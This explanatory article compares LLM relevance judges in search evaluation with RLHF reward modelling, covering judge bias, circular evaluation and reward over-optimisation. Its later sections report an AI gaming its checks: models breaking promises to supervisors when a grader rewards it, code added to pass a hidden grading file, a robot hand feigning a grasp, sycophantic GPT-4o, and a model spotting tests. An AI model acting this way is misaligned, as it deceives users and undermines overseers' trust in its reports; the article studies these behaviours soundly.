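Another version answered the question without repeating its words, stating that "these orange cyprinids" keep growing. Most models gave these passages a 1 or a 2. Yu and colleagues interpret these grades as a failure to recognise relevance, but on UMBRELA's scale a 2 is a reasonable grade for an answer surrounded by unrelated text.

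Saha and colleagues found only a weak link between matching words and wrongly accepted articles, with a correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 for the Llama model. They used ordinary Wikipedia articles. Matching words may explain many more mistakes on pages designed to fool the judge, so a company should include such pages in its tests. The models were all small, and larger ones may be harder to fool.

Saha and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether models give the right rating for the right reason. For 120 queries, people had highlighted all the relevant text in Wikipedia articles. The researchers showed the models six examples and asked them to do the same. In one typical setting, people had also highlighted about 62% of the text that GPT-4.1-mini highlighted, and the model found about 72% of the human highlights. The models did worse when only a small part of a long article was relevant.

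This is limited evidence about the reasons behind the ratings, because the models highlighted text in a separate task and the highlights may not be what led to their ratings. People would also differ over what to highlight, and the study doesn't measure by how much.

### Single queries and close contests

An LLM judge is much more reliable on averages over many queries than on individual queries. In the TREC comparison, tau was 0.89 when the scores covered all 27 queries. It averaged 0.77 with random sets of nine queries and 0.55 with single queries. The judge's mistakes partly cancel out over many queries, as human raters' mistakes do.

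Thomas and colleagues saw the same difference. By one measure, GPT-4's ratings had a tau of 0.82 for the order of the search systems, but only 0.43 for the order of the queries by difficulty. Engineers who look through low-scoring queries for faults to fix will therefore find some that scored low because the judge was wrong, so a person should check the low-scoring queries before anyone changes the ranking.

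Language models are also less reliable for comparing systems of similar quality. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reanalysed the TREC data and found that tau fell to 0.51 among the 20 best systems, which means UMBRELA and the assessors disagreed about which system was better in roughly a quarter of the pairs. With only 27 queries, two human assessors might also have disagreed about systems this close. A company deciding whether to launch a small improvement has to make the same kind of comparison, and it needs many more than 27 queries, whether people or models rate them.

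### When a judge scores a ranker trained on its own labels

Adding more queries doesn't help if the LLM judge and the ranking model share the same biases. Suppose a company trains a ranking model on an LLM judge's labels, and the judge overrates pages that repeat the query. For the query "how to clean a steel water bottle", page A explains the method clearly, page B repeats the query in every heading but gives little advice, and page C is irrelevant. People rate the three pages 3, 1 and 0, while the judge rates them 2, 3 and 0.

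| Ranking | nDCG from the judge's ratings | nDCG from people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Old model: A, B, C | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| New model, trained on the judge's labels: B, A, C | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The new model has learned the judge's mistake, so the judge gives it a perfect score when it repeats that mistake. Testing on fresh queries wouldn't reveal the problem, just as it wouldn't reveal habits that human raters share.

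Faggioli and colleagues warned about this circularity in 2023. Ian Soboroff of NIST, who also worked on the TREC comparison, took the argument further in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024). In a passage that Clarke and Dietz quote, he wrote that "retrieval and evaluation are the same problem", since both require predicting which documents are relevant. If the language model's ratings are the standard, no ranking can score higher than the model's own, and a ranker that understands queries better will lose marks wherever it disagrees with the model.

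Clarke's team at the University of Waterloo showed that a competitor could exploit this. The team pooled results from 15 rankings, had GPT-4o grade and compare them, and submitted the resulting ranking to TREC. The entry ranked fifth when scored with UMBRELA and 28th when scored by the human assessors.

Clarke and Dietz also simulated what would happen if every team re-sorted its results with UMBRELA's own labels. Twelve systems then scored above 0.95 when UMBRELA judged them, but only 0.68 to 0.72 when people did. Among the top five systems, tau between UMBRELA's ranking and the human ranking was −0.40, so the two tended to be in opposite order. The simulation is an extreme case, because a ranker trained on a judge's labels would only approximate them on new queries.

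Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, found the same bias without copying any labels. They turned eight ranking models from three families into judges. Each judge tended to score its own ranking highest, followed by rankings from the same family. Two of the families also favoured each other over the third, so choosing a judge from a different family may not avoid the bias. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, also found that LLM judges significantly favoured LLM-based rankers, though a preliminary test found no bias against AI-written text.

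Part of the gap between machine and human scores may come from missing human ratings. In the study by Meng and colleagues, between 12% and 29% of the top ten passages from one family of rankers had no human rating, so they counted as irrelevant.

Companies can avoid circular evaluation by using evidence that doesn't come from the language model. Microsoft checks its LLM judge against data from real searchers. Pinterest uses its LLM judge for many experiments, but Wang and colleagues state in a footnote that it still uses human ratings when an experiment changes the ranking model.

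### Training on machine labels

When a language model is used both to train a ranking system and to score it, the score is untrustworthy, but the system may still be good. In the simulation by Clarke and Dietz, re-sorting the results by UMBRELA's labels consistently raised the systems' scores under human ratings too. A model trained to imitate those labels could plausibly gain some of the same benefit.

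When Microsoft retrained parts of Bing's ranker on the LLM's labels and kept everything else the same, relevance improved in one step by about as much as it normally did in six months. Thomas and colleagues don't give the underlying figures or say how they measured the gain.

Apple trained its App Store ranker on plentiful clicks and downloads and on scarce human ratings of how well an app fits a query. It used its fine-tuned language model to add millions of ratings, then tested the new ranker on human ratings that had not been used to train that model. Over the top seven results, nDCG rose from 0.760 to 0.761. When Apple scored the results by clicks and downloads instead, nDCG rose from 0.403 to 0.407.

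These gains are tiny, but a worldwide live test confirmed that the new ranker was better. The share of search sessions that led to a download rose by 0.24%. If 500 of every 1,000 sessions led to a download before, about 501 would afterwards. Christakopoulou and colleagues consider this significant for a mature ranker, and the gain was largest on long-tail queries. The evidence avoids the circularity problem because it comes from human ratings and users' downloads.

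A language model can also rank a whole list of results instead of grading each one. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) describes a search system that trains its retrieval and ranking models on such rankings. A long list is too much for the model to sort at once, so one method gives it small, overlapping groups of documents, one group at a time. According to the paper, language models label more consistently than people do. This helps only when the labels are correct, because a ranker also learns consistent mistakes.

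The long-term effects of using LLM judges are unknown. Clarke and Dietz predict that machine and human ratings will agree less as developers build LLM judges into more of their systems. Apple kept its human ratings and click data in the training set, which should limit how much its ranker picks up the LLM judge's tendencies.

### Dividing the work between people and models

A company that wants to use an LLM judge could divide the work like this:

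1. Collect judgements from real searchers, and use half to choose the model and prompt and the other half to test the choice.
2. Let the judge rate ordinary results in the languages and subjects where it passed the test.
3. Give people the groups where it did badly. At Pinterest, for example, tau between the query scores from machine and human ratings was 0.65 in the United States but only 0.48 in France and 0.47 in Germany.
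4. Have people rate pages on health and money, pages that seem written to fool the judge, and long pages with one useful paragraph.
5. Ask the judge to compare some pairs of pages twice, in both orders, and send the contradictory answers to people. The small models that Yu and colleagues tested contradicted themselves on 24% to 45% of pairs. When they gave the same answer both times, they were right 85% to 93% of the time.
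6. Use human ratings or live experiments for the final decision on any ranking model that learned from the judge or resembles it.

The company also needs a random sample that people and the judge both rate. If they agree about 80% of the time, a margin of error of *m* requires 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / *m*² ratings.

| Margin of error | Human ratings needed |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 246 |
| 3 percentage points | 683 |
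| 2 percentage points | 1,537 |

These numbers apply to each group the company wants to check separately. Ten languages at a margin of 3 points would take 6,830 ratings, or about $2,300 at the earlier estimate of 34 cents each. The ratings should cover many different queries, because mistakes on results for the same query tend to be correlated.

The sample can also correct a comparison between two rankings. Suppose the judge scores a new ranking 2 points higher than the old one on a 100-point scale. In the sample, people score the new ranking 4 points lower than the judge does, and the old one 2.5 points lower. The judge's scores therefore overstate the new ranking's lead by 1.5 points, and the corrected lead is 0.5 points. If the margin of error on that correction is 1 point, the company needs a larger sample to tell whether the new ranking is better.

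How often to repeat the check depends on what might have changed. Having the judge re-rate a fixed set every day is cheap and shows whether the judge has changed, for instance because its supplier updated the model. A fixed set doesn't include new kinds of query or page, so people also need to rate a fresh sample, which Bing does weekly. The company should repeat the full test after any change to the model, prompt or guidelines, and before using the judge in a new language. It needs about 1,100 human ratings in each of two checks to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in agreement from 80% to 75% between them.

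Microsoft has also had to build harder test sets of searchers' judgements over time, because better models agree with nearly all the easy judgements and the scores no longer show which model or prompt is best.

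## How ratings for search compare with feedback used to train chatbots

The language models that now rate search results learned partly from human judgements themselves. Companies commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score.
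3. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training program makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Collecting people's comparisons of chatbot answers resembles a side-by-side test of search results, and training the reward model on them is almost the same as training a ranking model on pairs. But a search engine doesn't write the pages it ranks, so it has no equivalent of the final step, in which the chatbot is trained to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

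### From simulated robots to chatbots

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used the method to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. Contractors watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and usually took three to five seconds to choose the better one. They made 700 comparisons for a typical robot task and 5,500 for a game. The researchers themselves used 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, which took less than an hour.

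The researchers asked people to compare clips because people found this much easier to do consistently than scoring them. The main text doesn't give the number of contractors or how often they agreed. The researchers assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied RLHF to GPT-3 to make InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote sample answers for the model to imitate, then ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts.

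These contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who took no screening test and supplied no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, the kappas are about 0.45 and 0.55, so chatbot raters also disagree often. Even so, raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

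By 2026, contractors' comparisons were one of several sources of reward. Companies also have language models compare answers, much as search companies use LLM judges. Chatbot companies also write rubrics listing what a good answer to a particular prompt should contain, and have a person or a model check answers against each item. In mathematics and programming, software can often check the result or run the code, so no rater is needed. For specialist subjects, companies pay people with relevant training, such as GlobalLogic's super raters.

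Developers rarely publish how much weight they give each feedback signal. OpenAI considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The weights it gives these signals shape the chatbot's behaviour, just as the weights in a recommendation system shape its feed.

### The same formula for pages and answers

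Reward models commonly use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Each contestant has a strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If each strength is *e* raised to the power of a score *r*, then

P(A beats B) = e^*r*_A / (e^*r*_A + e^*r*_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

This is RankNet's formula with answers in place of pages. When raters prefer A, training also minimises the same loss, −ln P(A beats B).

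Burges and colleagues knew of Bradley and Terry's model but considered it too restrictive for search. They wanted to allow training targets in which A is certain to beat B, which the model can't represent with finite strengths. The difference matters little in practice, because the loss for a pair with a clear winner is the same either way.

The two fields also found similar ways to save computation. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, but Ouyang and colleagues processed all the pairs for a prompt together, so the reward model scored each answer only once. This also stopped the model from overfitting to the comparisons. Microsoft had sped up RankNet by grouping the pairs for each query.

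The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so it can't show whether both answers are good or both are bad. OpenAI therefore shifted the scores so that the answers its contractors had written averaged zero. The limitation matters because the reward model learns from pairs but has to score each answer on its own, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out.

A chess player's rating is based on many games, but a chatbot's answer may appear in only one comparison, and most of the answers it will write appear in none. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) offers a theoretical justification for using the Bradley-Terry formula with so few comparisons per answer. The reward model still has to generalise from the text of the answers people compared, and its scores become less reliable when the chatbot starts writing very different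 answers.

### Over-optimisation

If raters slightly overrate long texts, a ranking model trained on their ratings can promote the longest existing pages, and website owners may respond by writing longer ones. A chatbot trained on such ratings can learn to make all its answers longer, eventually longer than any the raters saw.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, report seeing chatbots give very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. Measuring the problem required far more judgements than they could buy from people, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a chatbot against each smaller model and checked the results with the gold model.

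The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. This happened when they trained the chatbot and also when they used *best-of-n*, in which the chatbot writes *n* answers and the reward model picks one. For best-of-n, they found that

gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the chatbot's usual ones. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. α determines how fast quality rises at first, and β determines how strongly it is pulled down later. The table uses invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β.

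| Answers to choose from | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, choosing from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from ten. Gao and colleagues worked out their formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because the reward model scores answers unlike those it was trained on, where a rule such as "longer is better" no longer holds. Random errors in the reward model can't explain the fall. If errors vary as much as true quality does, an answer that scores 2 points above average is only about 1 point better than average, so choosing a higher score still helps.

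Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than guessing. Developers often penalise the chatbot for moving away from its starting point, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. In these experiments the penalty worked no better than stopping the training early, though the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings.

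Another remedy is to keep collecting comparisons as the system changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected them only at the start, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the rallies went on endlessly. Search companies need fresh ratings because the web changes, while chatbot developers need them partly because training changes the chatbot's answers.

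Later work found over-optimisation in methods that train a chatbot directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that correcting for answer length didn't eliminate it and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined how much a given amount of comparison data can improve a chatbot. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that rule, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. It also roughly doubles the KL divergence that developers can allow before further optimisation stops helping. The comparisons all came from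 the chatbot's original answers, so the rule may be too pessimistic for a company that collects new comparisons during training.

Both sets of experiments treat the gold model's scores as the truth. Aouad and colleagues also tested their rule on labels with random errors, and it still held. But neither study covers mistakes that most human raters share.

### Learning what the grader wants

A chatbot can also learn about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether training makes a model put what its grader rewards ahead of what its users or developers want. This is hard to detect from ordinary behaviour, because the grader usually rewards what the developers want.

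The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The copies then faced a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

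| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. Across 14 coding tests, the model also sided with the grader more often on average as training went on. The results changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict that didn't involve the grader. This suggests that the model had become more sensitive to graders in particular, not just easier to influence with documents.

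The trend varied between tests. The run included no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. But the study shows that this tendency can grow as a side effect of training for ability.

An ordinary ranking model has no comparable representation of a grader. LambdaMART works only from numbers that describe a query and a page, so it has no information about the raters and can't process a document about what they want. Højmark and colleagues similarly distinguish models that earn high rewards through habit alone from reward-seeking models, whose behaviour depends on what they have learned about the grader.

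The case is less clear for a language model fine-tuned to rank pages. Its earlier training data may have included text about search raters, but the study tested models that write answers and code, not models that rank pages.

### When users reward flattery

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

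OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI called this an early assessment and blamed the combination of changes, so the case doesn't show how much harm the thumbs data would have done by themselves.

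Flattery in chatbots is similar to clickbait, because people click on a headline before reading the page and approve of an answer before acting on it. A search engine can record when a disappointed reader leaves a bad page within seconds. But someone who quits a job because a chatbot praised the idea may not regret it until months after giving the answer a thumbs-up.

OpenAI's live test didn't reveal the problem either. It measured users' ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used the chatbot, so it relied largely on the same kind of approval that the new reward had encouraged. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and launched the update because users seemed to like it. OpenAI later promised to let such concerns block a launch even when test results are good.

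In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. YouTube and Facebook had also turned to measures of satisfaction after problems with engagement. But people can be satisfied for a long time with something false, as YouTube found with videos about a flat Earth, so a chatbot also needs evaluators who check whether its answers are right.

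### Which lessons carry over

Written standards are as necessary for chatbots as for search. OpenAI gave InstructGPT's contractors detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. It now publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, much as Google's guidelines describe good results. A standard has to specify which goal comes first when two conflict. InstructGPT's contractors put helpfulness first when they supplied training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished model. The reward model therefore learned a somewhat different standard from the one used to judge the finished model.

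As with search ratings, developers can also check chatbot feedback by measuring how often raters agree, but raters can agree and still be wrong. For example, two raters who are both impressed by a confident tone may both approve a wrong answer.

Developers also need separate test data. Ouyang and colleagues put each customer's prompts in either the training set or the test set, and had the second group of contractors judge the results. They trained reward models on the choices of four-fifths of their raters and tested them on the rest. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters they had learned from and 69.6% of those made by new raters. The small drop suggests that the models had learned more than the habits of particular raters. However, all the raters came from the same suppliers, so they may have shared habits that users don't have.

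A hidden test protects less well against a model that can recognise tests. A conventional ranking model gives the same page the same score whether or not anyone is measuring it, but Højmark and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a user and a grader as a test and submitted the code the user wanted. They selected the example, so it doesn't show how common this behaviour is.

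Ratings of pages stay useful when a search engine's ranking changes, but a new version of a chatbot writes new answers that nobody has rated. Random rating errors also do more harm in chatbot training. They tend to cancel out when a company compares two search systems over thousands of queries, but optimising a chatbot against a reward model favours answers that the reward model scores too high.

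### Answers that raters can't check

A search rater who can't judge a medical page can at least look up who published it. A chatbot may write a long program or mathematical proof that exists nowhere else, so raters have no publisher's reputation to check and may reward whatever looks right. Gao and colleagues mention an early example in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball.

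Buying more comparisons doesn't help if most raters are fooled in the same way, because the reward model will learn to predict the mistake more accurately. The proposed remedies are meant to improve the judgements instead.

Automatic checks work well when a task has a definite result, but a model can learn to pass the check instead of doing the task. In one example from the o3 study, a model added unrelated code to its answer because a hidden grading file tested for it. Developers also can't use these checks to judge whether legal advice is wise.

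Experts can catch mistakes that other raters miss, but they are expensive and may still need days to check a long piece of work. Rubrics can make checking easier by dividing it into smaller questions, if whoever writes them knows what could go wrong.

In *recursive reward modelling*, a more ambitious proposal, people first train AI assistants on tasks they can judge, then use those assistants to help judge harder ones. For a long report, one assistant might check the sources and another the calculations, while a person makes the final decision. Gao and colleagues describe RLHF as a first step towards this approach and note that it has theoretical limits. In a related proposal called debate, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge.

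Both methods depend on people being able to judge the help they receive. If training has taught the assistants to sound convincing, their help could make raters more confident without making them more accurate. Assistants built from the same model as the chatbot may also miss the same mistakes.

### Direct forerunner or superficial likeness

Search rating can reasonably be seen as a direct forerunner of RLHF. Microsoft Research and Microsoft's search team began working together on ranking in 2004, thirteen years before the experiments with robots and Atari games. They already had paid raters, graded judgements and a model that learned from pairs. Some companies now supply raters for both search and RLHF.

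*LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) treats all possible answers as a collection of documents, from which the chatbot retrieves likely answers and the reward model ranks them more carefully. Jin and colleagues trained chatbots with loss functions borrowed from search, including one inspired by LambdaRank. They report average relative improvements of 38.9% on one chatbot test and 13.7% on another. These results show that search techniques can be useful for chatbots, but the two tasks still differ. As Jin and colleagues acknowledge, a chatbot builds its answer piece by piece, which a retrieval system does not.

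Work on search ranking came first, but chatbot training seems to have drawn on the same older statistics rather than grown out of that work. Christiano and colleagues cite Bradley and Terry, the Elo ratings used in chess, and earlier research on learning from preferences, but not RankNet or other work on search ranking.

The likeness could be called superficial because those statistics are so general. The same formula predicts chess results, and chess is not a forerunner of chatbots. On this view, what matters is how a company uses the scores. A search engine uses them to sort existing pages, while RLHF uses them to change the system that produces the answers.

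Over-optimisation can affect both chatbots and search engines. Gao and colleagues found that quality fell when the reward model had too many answers to choose from, even with best-of-n, which only ranks finished answers and never changes the chatbot. A search engine that picks ten pages from millions can also favour pages that its model wrongly scores highly, especially when website owners write pages to exploit the model's errors. The difference in over-optimisation is one of degree, whereas siding with the grader is different in kind because it requires a model that can represent the grader, which a conventional ranking model can't do.
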